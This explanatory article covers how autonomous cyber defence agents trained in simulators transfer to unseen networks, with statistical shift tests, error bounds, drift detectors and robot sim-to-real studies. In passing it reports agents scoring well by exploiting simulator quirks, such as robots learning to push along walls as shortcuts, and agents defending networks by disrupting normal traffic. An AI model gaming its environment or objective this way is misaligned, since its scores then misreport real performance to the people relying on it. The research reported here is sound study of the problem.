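# How Well Autonomous Agents Tested in Simulated Networks Perform on Networks They Have Not Seen

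## What it means for an agent's performance to transfer

An autonomous cyber defence agent is a program that monitors a computer network and responds to intrusions without a person approving each step. It might isolate a machine, reset it to a clean copy, or do nothing. Researchers often build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Errors on a working network would cause real outages, so developers usually train the agent in a simulator, a program that imitates a network's behaviour without running real machines. The agent's performance transfers to the extent that it defends the target network, where it will eventually work, as well as it defended the simulated one. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists transferability among the requirements for autonomous defence because agents will have to cope with environments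 that differ from the one they trained in.

### An agent on three machines

An agent might defend a network with a workstation, a web server and a database. At each time step it receives an observation, here three bits, one per machine, where a 1 means that a sensor has raised an alert. The agent then picks one of four actions: wait, or restore one of the three machines from a clean copy. It then receives a number called the reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives sample rewards of −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for not intervening. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and is usually a trained neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, and the return is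 the sum of the rewards in that episode.

Suppose an episode lasts five steps, and the −2 is applied at the end of each step for every machine the intruder then holds. Under a crude policy, the agent restores any machine whose bit is 1 and otherwise waits. Step one is quiet and earns +0.1. In step two an intruder takes the workstation, the sensor misses it, and the agent waits, for a reward of −1.9. In step three the alert appears and the agent restores the workstation, for a reward of −1. Steps four and five are quiet and add 0.2, so the return is −2.6. If the agent had waited throughout and the intruder had also taken the web server in step four, the return would have been −11.5. This second return is the no-action baseline, which is needed to judge whether −2.6 is a good score.

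The same policy might then run in a second office with the same machines, wiring and attack, but where the staff sometimes trip the sensors by accident. If false alarms appear in steps four and five, the agent restores two healthy machines. Each restore brings a penalty of 1, whereas waiting would have earned a reward of 0.1, so the return drops to −4.8.

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after it. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum used above, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. A defender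 sees alerts, not the true state, so the exact model is a *partially observable* process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state.

The toy network has only eight states because it has three machines, each either clean or compromised. Hicks and colleagues note that a single real workstation may hold a terabyte of state, and somebody has to decide which few numbers to extract from it. They also point out that the "environment" in this framework includes everything except the defending agent, even the users and the attacker. A familiar network with a new attacker is therefore formally a new environment.

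### Where researchers test agents

*Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025) defines a simulated network as a finite state machine written in code, and an emulated network as a group of virtual machines or containers. Restoring a workstation only changes a variable in a simulated network, but in an emulated one it runs a procedure on an operating system, which takes time and may fail. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes the choice as a ladder on which both realism and the resources needed for each interaction increase.

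Simulators use so little computation per step that they can run the millions of steps many learning algorithms need. According to Du and Kiekintveld, however, they leave out authentication delays, actions that partly fail, dependencies between services, and the rhythm of ordinary user traffic. An agent can also score very well by exploiting a quirk of the simulator that no real network shares, then behave unpredictably elsewhere.

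Emulated machines run real software, so many of those quirks disappear, but scripts usually still simulate the users and the attackers. Emulated networks are also slow. On the one that Du and Kiekintveld built, the agent acts every five seconds, so a million steps would take 58 days. These test networks also tend to be small. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found a handful of earlier projects that had both trained and evaluated defenders on running networks, and all of those networks had fewer than ten machines.

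A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for exercises and tests. Many ranges consist of virtual machines, and these differ from other sets of emulated machines mostly in the tools built around them. Nyberg and colleagues ran a network of 37 virtual machines on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range, which can restore the whole network to a saved snapshot before each episode. Simulated users exchange email and open files. The automated attack tool logs its successes and failures, so the experimenters can check afterwards which machines it took over. The setup has no employees with deadlines, no adversary with its own goals, and no organisation that is harmed when the defender shuts off the wrong server.

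A live network, one in ordinary use with real users and data, has all of these, but the experimenter loses most of the means of controlling and measuring a test. The experimenter can't reset the network to the same starting state, and a real intruder doesn't provide a log of the attack. It is also still only one network. The term "operational network" does not always mean a live one. Du and Kiekintveld use it for a network that, as they state, is emulated and has no real users or attackers.

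Most published scores come from simulation alone. Vyas and colleagues reviewed 55 papers and found a shortage of open-source training environments with emulated or real machines, and Nyberg and colleagues still describe most work as purely simulated. For an early test of transfer from simulation to emulation, Du and Kiekintveld cite a 66 per cent success rate for policies moved from CybORG, a widely used simulator, to its matching emulator. According to Vyas and colleagues, the transferred agents were attackers, so the result is weaker evidence about defence than it looks. They think the failures probably came from overfitting to the simulator's observations, which arrived in discrete steps, while the emulator's arrived in continuous time.

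### From one decision process to a family

A Markov decision process describes one network. Its transition probabilities are specific to that network's machines, their software and the attacker. If the owner adds a machine, the result is a different process. Describing deployment therefore requires a family of processes and a way to specify which one the agent is in.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the standard formulation, the contextual Markov decision process. It adds a variable c, the context, which stays fixed during an episode but may change between episodes. The context determines the starting state, transition probabilities, observations and rewards. For a computer network, c would specify the topology (the machines and their connections), the software, the users' habits and the attacker. The agent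 may or may not be able to observe c. A policy's score is its expected return averaged over contexts, weighted by their probability.

In this language, testing for transfer means choosing one set of contexts for training and another for testing. Transfer is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training in the test contexts. The generalisation gap is performance in the training environments minus performance in unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the test score, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The move from simulator to reality fits the same scheme, with the agent training only on simulated contexts and then being used in real ones.

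When an agent is tested on the same problem it was trained on, the family contains only one problem. Kirk and colleagues call such environments "singleton" environments, and Nyberg and colleagues report that singleton testing is common in cyber defence. Singleton testing can check whether the learning algorithm found a good policy for the problem it was given, but not how that policy responds when the problem changes. For example, five layouts, four software builds, three patterns of user activity and two attackers make 120 contexts, and a singleton test covers only one of them. Evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning gives little reason to assume that the policy would do well in the other 119. The survey describes policies that did badly on slightly adjusted versions of their training environment, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting state was new.

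Testing on unseen contexts can still be easy or hard. Suppose the training networks had 5 to 20 machines and light or moderate user traffic. A test network of 12 machines with light traffic lies inside the training range, and one of 40 machines lies outside it. Kirk and colleagues call an intermediate case combinatorial interpolation, in which each value is familiar but the combination is new. An example is a small test network with moderate traffic, if the small networks in training always had light traffic and the large ones always had moderate traffic. "Tested on unseen networks" could refer to any of these three cases.

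The formulation assumes that the set of actions stays the same across contexts, which is not always true of computer networks. Adding a fourth machine to the toy network lengthens the observation from three bits to four and adds a fifth action. A neural network with fixed inputs and outputs cannot accept the new observation. The earlier tests on running networks that Nyberg and colleagues reviewed all had some version of this problem, and the agents would need retraining whenever the network changed. Nyberg and colleagues instead define the process over types of thing, such as hosts and connections, without fixing how many there are. The drawback is that the best policy for the whole collection of networks need not be the best one for any particular network in it.

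### Four kinds of change

There are formulas for how much changes between training and target, but what changes also matters. The agent may see something different, the network may respond differently, other people and programs may act on the network differently, or the owner may judge the outcome by a different standard.

A change in what an agent observes can worsen its performance even when everything else stays the same. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) wrote out one simulated ransomware intrusion of eleven events, five of them malicious, in three log formats. Two rule-based agents read the logs, and both detected all five malicious events in every format. The agents also had to name the process responsible, or the machine where there was no process. One agent's score on this task fell from five out of five to three out of five in the third format, which stores a process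 and its network connection in separate rows. The other agent joined the rows, and its score did not drop. A test with eleven events and two hand-written agents cannot show how common such failures are, but it does show that an agent can keep a perfect detection score while losing another ability the defender needs. Simulators can cause a related problem by giving agents what Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations, such as a flag copied from the program's memory that marks a machine as compromised. No sensor on a real network could supply that flag reliably.

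The network's response covers what happens after an action: how long a restoration takes, whether it works, and which other services stop in the meantime. Many simulators give every action the same duration and let the defender and attacker take turns, while on a real network their actions overlap. Benchmarks vary these dynamics less often than the starting state. Of the 55 environments catalogued by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the starting state and only 19 varied the dynamics, partly because rearranging a simulated world is easier than building one with adjustable dynamics. On a computer network, the starting state and the dynamics tend to change together, since a new server alters both the layout and the consequences of isolating its neighbour.

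Users and attackers are mathematically part of the network's response, but they deserve separate treatment because they can change overnight while the machines stay the same. Hicks and colleagues warn that training against simplistic or predictable attackers produces brittle policies, and that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend the network by disrupting normal traffic.

Lastly, what counts as success depends on the network's owner. If the penalty for restoring a workstation is 3 instead of 1, because the person using it loses a morning's work, the toy agent's first episode returns −4.6 instead of −2.6, although the agent did the same things. The two returns are not comparable, so their difference is weak evidence about the policy. An owner's standards can also include rules. The tests by Barbieri and colleagues require the agent to collect evidence before isolating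 a production machine, so an agent from an organisation without that rule could stop the intrusion and still fail.

### From a score to a claim about the target

Three terms from experimental methodology distinguish the ways a test result can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines them for trials of people using AI, and they apply to agents on networks with little adjustment. Internal validity is the degree to which the observed effect came from the thing under test rather than from some other difference between the runs. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it stands for, for instance whether a high return means a well-defended network. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the test conditions. Starting every episode on a range from the same snapshot considerably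 improves internal validity but does not by itself improve external validity.

How much an evaluator can do about external validity depends on whether they can describe the target network. Sometimes they can, as when the owner plans to add forty Linux machines or switch to a different logging product. Barbieri and colleagues divide the description of a test environment into a fixed region and a free region. In their example, the attack campaign requires Windows domain services, so every valid test network must have them, while the topology, patch level and logging system can vary. An evaluator can then build networks that differ in the free items and measure how the agent performs on each. Hicks and colleagues recommend a similar exercise before training, in which the developers list what they are unsure of: variations in the network, the likely mix of users and attackers, and the defender's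 own errors, such as mistaking harmless software for malware.

Other targets cannot be sampled in this way, so it is harder to decide what can be claimed about them in advance. An agent may be meant for whichever network needs it next year, with software nobody has yet installed. The evaluator cannot list the possible contexts or say how probable each one is, so there is nothing to draw a fair sample from. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct families of problems in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. The evaluator therefore has to make some assumption, most often that the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. Good scores on all 120 networks in the earlier count would support a claim about networks drawn in the same way as those 120. They would not be evidence of how the agent would perform for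 a customer whose factory controllers produce no logs it can read.

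## How the difference between training and target is measured

Some published measures compare data from the training and target environments and produce a distance or a probability. Others turn a difference between the environments into a limit on how much worse an agent could perform. Researchers also compare scores directly, for instance by the percentage drop in return or the correlation between simulator scores and real ones. All of these measures require some data from the target, so a developer who has no logs from the target network and can't run anything on it can't compute them.

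### Comparing two sets of records

Suppose a developer has 1,000 records from a simulator and 1,000 from the target network, each holding the number of logins, alerts and open connections in one minute. The two sets will differ a little even if the same process produced both. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is too large to be explained by chance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The tester picks a significance level, often 0.05, and computes a single number, the test statistic, from the two sets. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below the significance level, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal.

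The significance level caps the rate of false alarms. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, depends on the size of the difference and the number of records. A test that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that two networks are alike, since the tester may have had too few records to detect one.

Testers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a single quantity, such as logins per minute, between the simulator and the target. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70 per cent of simulated minutes contain ten logins or fewer, but only 45 per cent of real minutes do, the statistic is at least 0.25. A tester can run the test on every column of the data and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. But testing each column separately can miss a change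 in how the columns relate. If alerts rise with logins in the simulator but are unrelated to logins on the target, each column may still have the same distribution in both.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from a family of smooth functions that each assign a number to a record. For each function, they take its average over the training distribution minus its average over the target distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest such difference within the family. Nobody has to search the functions one by one. If a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two records, defines the family, the calculation reduces to three averages:

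MMD² = (average similarity of two training records) + (average similarity of two target records) − 2 × (average similarity of a training record and a target record)

If the average similarity between records is 0.6 within the first set, 0.5 within the second and 0.3 across the two, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the distributions are identical, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero, apart from sampling noise. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the records between the two sets many times and recompute MMD² after each shuffle.

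The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions the discrepancy can detect. With the common Gaussian kernel, the true discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical, whereas a polynomial kernel of degree two can't separate distributions that share a mean and variance. Gretton and colleagues also show that a test's performance at a fixed sample size can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the distributions.

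The classifier test gives a number that is easier to interpret than an MMD of 0.7. The tester labels training records 0 and target records 1, mixes them, and trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the labels. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining records. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy should be near 50 per cent, and on 200 held-out records it would exceed about 56 per cent only one time in twenty. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 per cent, then by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula, the test would detect the difference about 41 per cent of the time with 200 held-out records and about 94 per cent of the time with 1,000.

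The tester can also inspect which features the classifier relied on. This is useful for computer networks because internal addresses alone might identify the network every time. The classifier would then be 100 per cent accurate, even if the policy never uses addresses.

### How many samples a detector needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on image classifiers. It used two standard datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and altered only the test images. Some alterations added noise, or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others removed part of one class or changed images in ways designed to fool a classifier. The study varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of test images, from 10 to 10,000. It repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data and used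 a significance level of 0.05.

Images contain too many pixel values for simple tests to work well, so most of the methods compressed them first. The best method overall reused the classifier already trained to label the images. It ran this classifier on both sets and compared the output probabilities for each class using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction. With 100 test images, it detected 82 per cent of large shifts, 38 per cent of medium ones and 14 per cent of small ones. With 10,000, these rates rose to 100, 76 and 54 per cent, but the detection rate for weak noise was still only 10 per cent.

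To the researchers' surprise, separate tests on each compressed dimension did about as well as MMD on all of them together. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart needed more data, probably partly because it has to use half of the data for training. With 100 images, it detected 21 per cent of all the shifts, against 47 per cent for the best method. With 10,000 images, it detected 67 per cent, against 79 per cent.

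These detection rates apply to independent images, but an agent's records depend on one another, because a workstation that an intruder holds at 10:00 is likely still compromised at 10:01. A thousand consecutive records can therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent ones, and a test that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left this kind of data as an open problem.

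### Detecting a change while an agent acts

Work on agents has tried to fill that gap, mostly in games and simulated physics. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, still found no established benchmarks for detecting changed dynamics in common reinforcement learning environments, so they built some. Nasvytis and Franzmeyer (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, added tests in which the changes are correlated over time, as a failing sensor's errors often are. Their detector, DEXTER, computes 794 statistics for each time window of each variable it monitors.

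Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, cut the 794 statistics to two: the average over the window, and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than that of strong earlier detectors, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. They conclude that many different kinds of change show up in a few simple statistics.

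A later benchmark gives some reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of change. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors, not including DEEDEE, on a trained policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes, then ran 20 episodes of up to 500 steps for each of nine changes, introducing the change a third of the way through. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a step after the change than to a step at the same point of a normal episode. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For each of seven changes, the table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC.

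| Change | AUROC | Average steps until the alarm (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero at random | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements become larger | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements become larger gradually | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Observations arrive late | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334.0 |

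Noise makes individual readings look strange, so a detector can catch it almost at once. Delayed readings each look normal but arrive at the wrong time. In the last row, the environment behaves differently only after one particular action, and the detector never raised a useful alarm. On a computer network, the equivalents of the last two changes would be logs that arrive late and a restore procedure that works differently from the simulated one. Both are ordinary differences between a simulator and a real system. But the experiment used one policy in one simple game, and the researchers present it as a demonstration of their benchmark. They also added the delays to recordings of finished episodes, so the policy never had to act on late information.

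The long delays in the table come partly from a high alarm threshold. The detector that did best on four of the changes raises an alarm only if a score exceeds the highest in held-out normal data. Another detector detected the enlarged movements after 27 steps on average, though its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.899.

Mittag and colleagues also found that one detector scored well mostly because the end of an episode looks different from the beginning, even when nothing has gone wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared the later part of each altered episode with the earlier part, but 0.539 when they compared the same time steps in altered and normal episodes. A fair test of a network defender would also have to compare altered and normal episodes at the same time steps.

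### Harmless shifts and harmful ones

A detector can correctly report that the data have changed even when the change doesn't affect performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles in one half of a full turn and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but the shift had a negligible effect on accuracy.

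A p-value measures the evidence that two distributions differ, and with enough data even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. Whether the difference matters depends on which features the policy uses and which mistakes are serious. Even a large distance between the distributions doesn't show how to fix the agent. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) makes this point about robot controllers, noting that distance from the training data doesn't specify which action to change, by how much or in which direction.

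Tests can also miss a harmful change because the relevant difference isn't in the data they compare. For example, two networks could have identical logs in which one record in ten is a remote login at night. On the training network these logins always come from intruders, but on the target they always come from a maintenance contractor. No test on the logs could tell the networks apart, however many records it used. A rule that was perfect in training would be wrong about a tenth of the target's records, and an agent that acted on it would lock out the contractor every night.

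One test in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes only the rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target in a small grid world. If the policy stays fixed, so do its observations, and a test that compares observations would miss the change in what counts as success. Tests on an agent's outputs can also miss important changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that steadily approves 73 per cent of credit applications but has begun approving them for different reasons, which somebody could exploit.

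Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by having a person label the examples that most clearly belong to the target, then checking the model's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the examples. On a network, an analyst would have to decide whether each alert was a real intrusion, and real intrusions may be rare.

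### A bound on classification error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, connect the difference between two environments to the number of mistakes a classifier makes. They consider a family of classification rules, a source domain with labelled examples and a target domain with few or none. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that every rule h in the family satisfies

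target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the rules in the family behave on the two domains. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples, and d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of rules. Counting disagreements does not require correct labels, so unlabelled data are enough in principle.

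The last term, λ, is the combined source and target error of the best joint predictor, the rule in the family that makes that sum smallest. If λ is large, no rule works well on both domains, and a low source error gives little assurance of a low target error. In the example of the night-time logins, the original rule's source error and the divergence are both 0. Any rule must be wrong about those logins on one network or the other, so λ is 0.1, which equals the target error.

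λ is the term that nobody can estimate without target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it accurately would have no need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They assumed it was small in their own experiments, which sorted product reviews into positive and negative. That is plausible for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for a book and for a frying pan. It's harder to justify for security alerts, whose meaning depends on what is normal in a given organisation. As with any claim about unseen networks, though, some assumption is unavoidable.

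Computing d exactly is also impractical for many families of rules. The researchers approximated it by training a classifier to separate source from target examples, as in the classifier test. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e. An accuracy of 60 per cent (e = 0.4) gives 0.2, so a rule with a source error of 0.05 would have a target error of at most 0.25 + λ. But the researchers acknowledge that this estimate tends to be too low, so the actual target error could be higher.

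In the review experiments, training on product types further from the target did lead to more errors. The numerical bound was much less useful. For training on books and DVDs with clothing as the target, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound could not guarantee better results than random guessing. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls the bound very conservative in many cases and replaces λ with a measure of how far the correct labels differ between the domains. Measuring that difference would still require labels from the target.

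### A bound on an agent's return

The bound on classification error concerns separate decisions, whereas an agent's mistake can affect everything that follows. The simulation lemma covers this case. It compares a fixed policy's expected discounted return, called its value, in two decision processes with the same states and actions, such as a simulator and the network it imitates. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard version for rewards between 0 and 1:

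|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V and V̂ are the policy's values in the two processes, γ is the discount factor, and ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward in any state. For each state, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences between the two processes' probabilities for every possible next state. The transition error ε_T is an upper limit on this norm that holds for every state.

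Suppose the rewards match exactly, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01. The highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The lemma allows a gap of up to 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. A policy with a value of 90 in the simulator is therefore guaranteed a value of only 40.5 on the target, although the simulator's probabilities are almost right.

An L1 difference of 0.01 means that 0.005 of the probability has moved from some next states to others, since the sum counts it once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Ending up in the wrong state can change future value by at most 100, its whole range. One step can thus add an error of up to 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, or 0.495 after discounting. With γ = 0.99, errors add up over the equivalent of 100 steps, which gives a maximum of 49.5. The horizon sets both the range of future value and the number of steps, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement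 Learning* (2022) describes the growth as quadratic. With γ = 0.9, the same transition error allows a gap of only 0.45 on a scale of 10.

Lobel and Parr show that the bound of 49.5 is too pessimistic. In the standard proof, a further 0.5 per cent of the probability diverges at every step, with no allowance for what has already diverged. By tracking how much probability the two processes still share, Lobel and Parr lower the bound in this example to 33.1. They also construct a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound can be lower. In a network version of that case, a clean network in the simulator stays clean forever and earns 1 per step, for a value of 100. On the real network, each step carries a 1-in-200 chance of a compromise that ends all further reward, so the value is 66.9.

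That gap is between one policy's results in two environments. Developers may also want to know how much performance they lose by training in the simulator instead of on the target. On the target, the simulator's best policy can fall short of the best possible policy by up to twice the bound, or about 66 here.

All of these numbers are upper bounds, and the real gap may be far smaller. If the simulator confuses two states in which the agent would do equally well, the error doesn't lower the agent's performance. Applying the lemma to a real network would require ε_T for every state, including those that occur only partway through an attack. If an event has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring on each visit to a state, it takes about 600 visits to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The two processes must also have the same states and actions, so the lemma doesn't cover a target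 with an extra server. The lemma is more useful for showing how small modelling errors build up over a long episode than for predicting a score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that better analysis of the gap won't help much, so progress has to come from changing how developers train simulators.

### Data that depend on the agent

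So far the difference has come from the environment. An agent's own behaviour changes the data too. Here is the alert bit of one workstation over five steps, on the same network and with the same intrusion at step two:

- A policy that always waits: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1
- A policy that restores the machine after an alert: 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

Updating an agent's policy can trigger a shift detector even when neither the network nor the intruder has changed. Given enough episodes, a two-sample test would detect a shift between records collected before and after the update. An agent may also change the environment itself, in which case the shift is real. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) lists "policy-induced feedback" among the reasons environments change.

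One remedy is to compare what follows a given state and action, rather than all the observations together. In the example, the two policies' records differ only after the first alert, once the policies act differently. The detector that ranked first overall in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues takes this approach. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of change.

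But this only works for actions that appear in the data. Before an agent starts work, the target's logs reflect the current security team's decisions. If the team never isolates the mail server during office hours, the logs can't show what would happen if an agent did. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for models learned from recorded data, with an extra term for the divergence between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. That term is large when an agent defends the network very differently from the current team, even if the logs are plentiful and the model fits them well.

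## Whether simulator scores predict real scores: the evidence from robots

A developer can also judge a simulator by running the same agents in it and in the real environment, then comparing the scores. This directly tests how well the simulator predicts real scores for those agents, without estimating distances or transition errors. Robotics has the most developed tests of this kind, partly because an experimenter can reset a room or a tabletop between agents.

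### Nine navigation agents in one room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine agents that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They had trained the agents in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of buildings. The agents differed in their sensors (colour images, measured depth, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings during training. None had trained in the test room, a laboratory of 6.5 by 10 metres. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles there in three layouts and scanned each layout into Habitat. Every agent attempted five routes per layout, three times each, in the room and in its scanned copy. That made 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

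A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. A second score, success weighted by path length, also rewarded short routes. For each score the researchers computed what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here sᵢ is agent i's score in the simulator, tᵢ is its score in the real room, and s̄ and t̄ are their averages over all agents. The coefficient is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

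The researchers began with roughly the settings of a 2019 competition held entirely in the Habitat simulator. The correlation between simulator and real scores was 0.603 for the path-weighted score and only 0.18 for success. Almost every agent succeeded nearly all the time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. On the path-weighted score, nine of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in a different order in the real room than in the simulator.

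One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when its bumper touched anything. The agents had learned to take shortcuts by pushing into walls. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest route that avoided the walls.

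The researchers then tested the agents, without retraining them, with sliding on or off and at eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, for 22 combinations in all. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the coefficient to 0.875 for the path-weighted score and 0.844 for success, and cut the reversals from nine to five. For example, three of the agents had path-weighted scores of 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58 in the real room. Their scores in the simulated room were 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 under the competition settings, and 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44 under the new settings, in the same order as the real scores.

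The improved figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers picked the settings that gave the highest coefficient for these nine agents in this room, then reported that same coefficient. They didn't check it on other agents or in another room. Nine agents is also a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.844 is wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. There is a good physical reason to turn off sliding, but real robots do make movement errors, so the researchers suspected that their model of those errors was wrong.

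### Weighing ranking mistakes by their size

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) took policies trained on data from real robot arms and tested them in a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real surface textures, and tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements.

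They saw two problems with relying on Pearson's coefficient alone. It penalises a simulator that ranks the policies correctly if the scores don't follow a straight line, and it can vary widely when the policies have similar real scores. Rank correlation avoids the first problem because it uses only each policy's place in the order, but it penalises swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

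Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, the violation is 0 if the simulator and reality agree on which is better. Otherwise it is the difference between the two real scores. The evaluator takes the largest violation involving each policy, then averages these values over all the policies. A lower result is better. Here are three invented policies and two invented simulators:

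| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Simulator X swaps the ranks of A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.05. The largest violations are 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.10 / 3 = 0.033. Simulator Y swaps the ranks of B and C, whose real scores differ by 0.45, so the MMRV is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30. The rank correlation is 0.5 for both simulators.

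On one of the two robots, Li and colleagues compared six policies on three kinds of task. SIMPLER averaged an MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation of 0.924. An easier method, which checks how closely each policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, averaged an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

When the task was to pick up a drinks can, the correlation was 0.976 and the MMRV 0.031, yet SIMPLER reversed the order of the top three policies. Their real success rates were 92, 91 and 85 per cent, and their simulated rates were 71, 79 and 86 per cent. With 75 real trials per policy, the real differences could easily be due to chance, so the low MMRV is reasonable. The correlation is high in large part because two of the policies were weak, one of them saved at the very start of its training. Among the four best policies, it falls to about 0.62, so choosing between several good agents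 is harder than the overall correlation suggests.

Li and colleagues also tested a prediction from SIMPLER on a real robot. In simulation, one policy was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and another was much less so. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the first policy's success rate fell from 29 per cent to zero, and the second's fell from 76 to 52 per cent.

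### Randomised training conditions

Developers often vary a simulator's friction, lighting, textures or movement errors at random during training, which is called domain randomisation. This keeps the policy from depending on any single value, and developers hope the real values fall within the range used in training.

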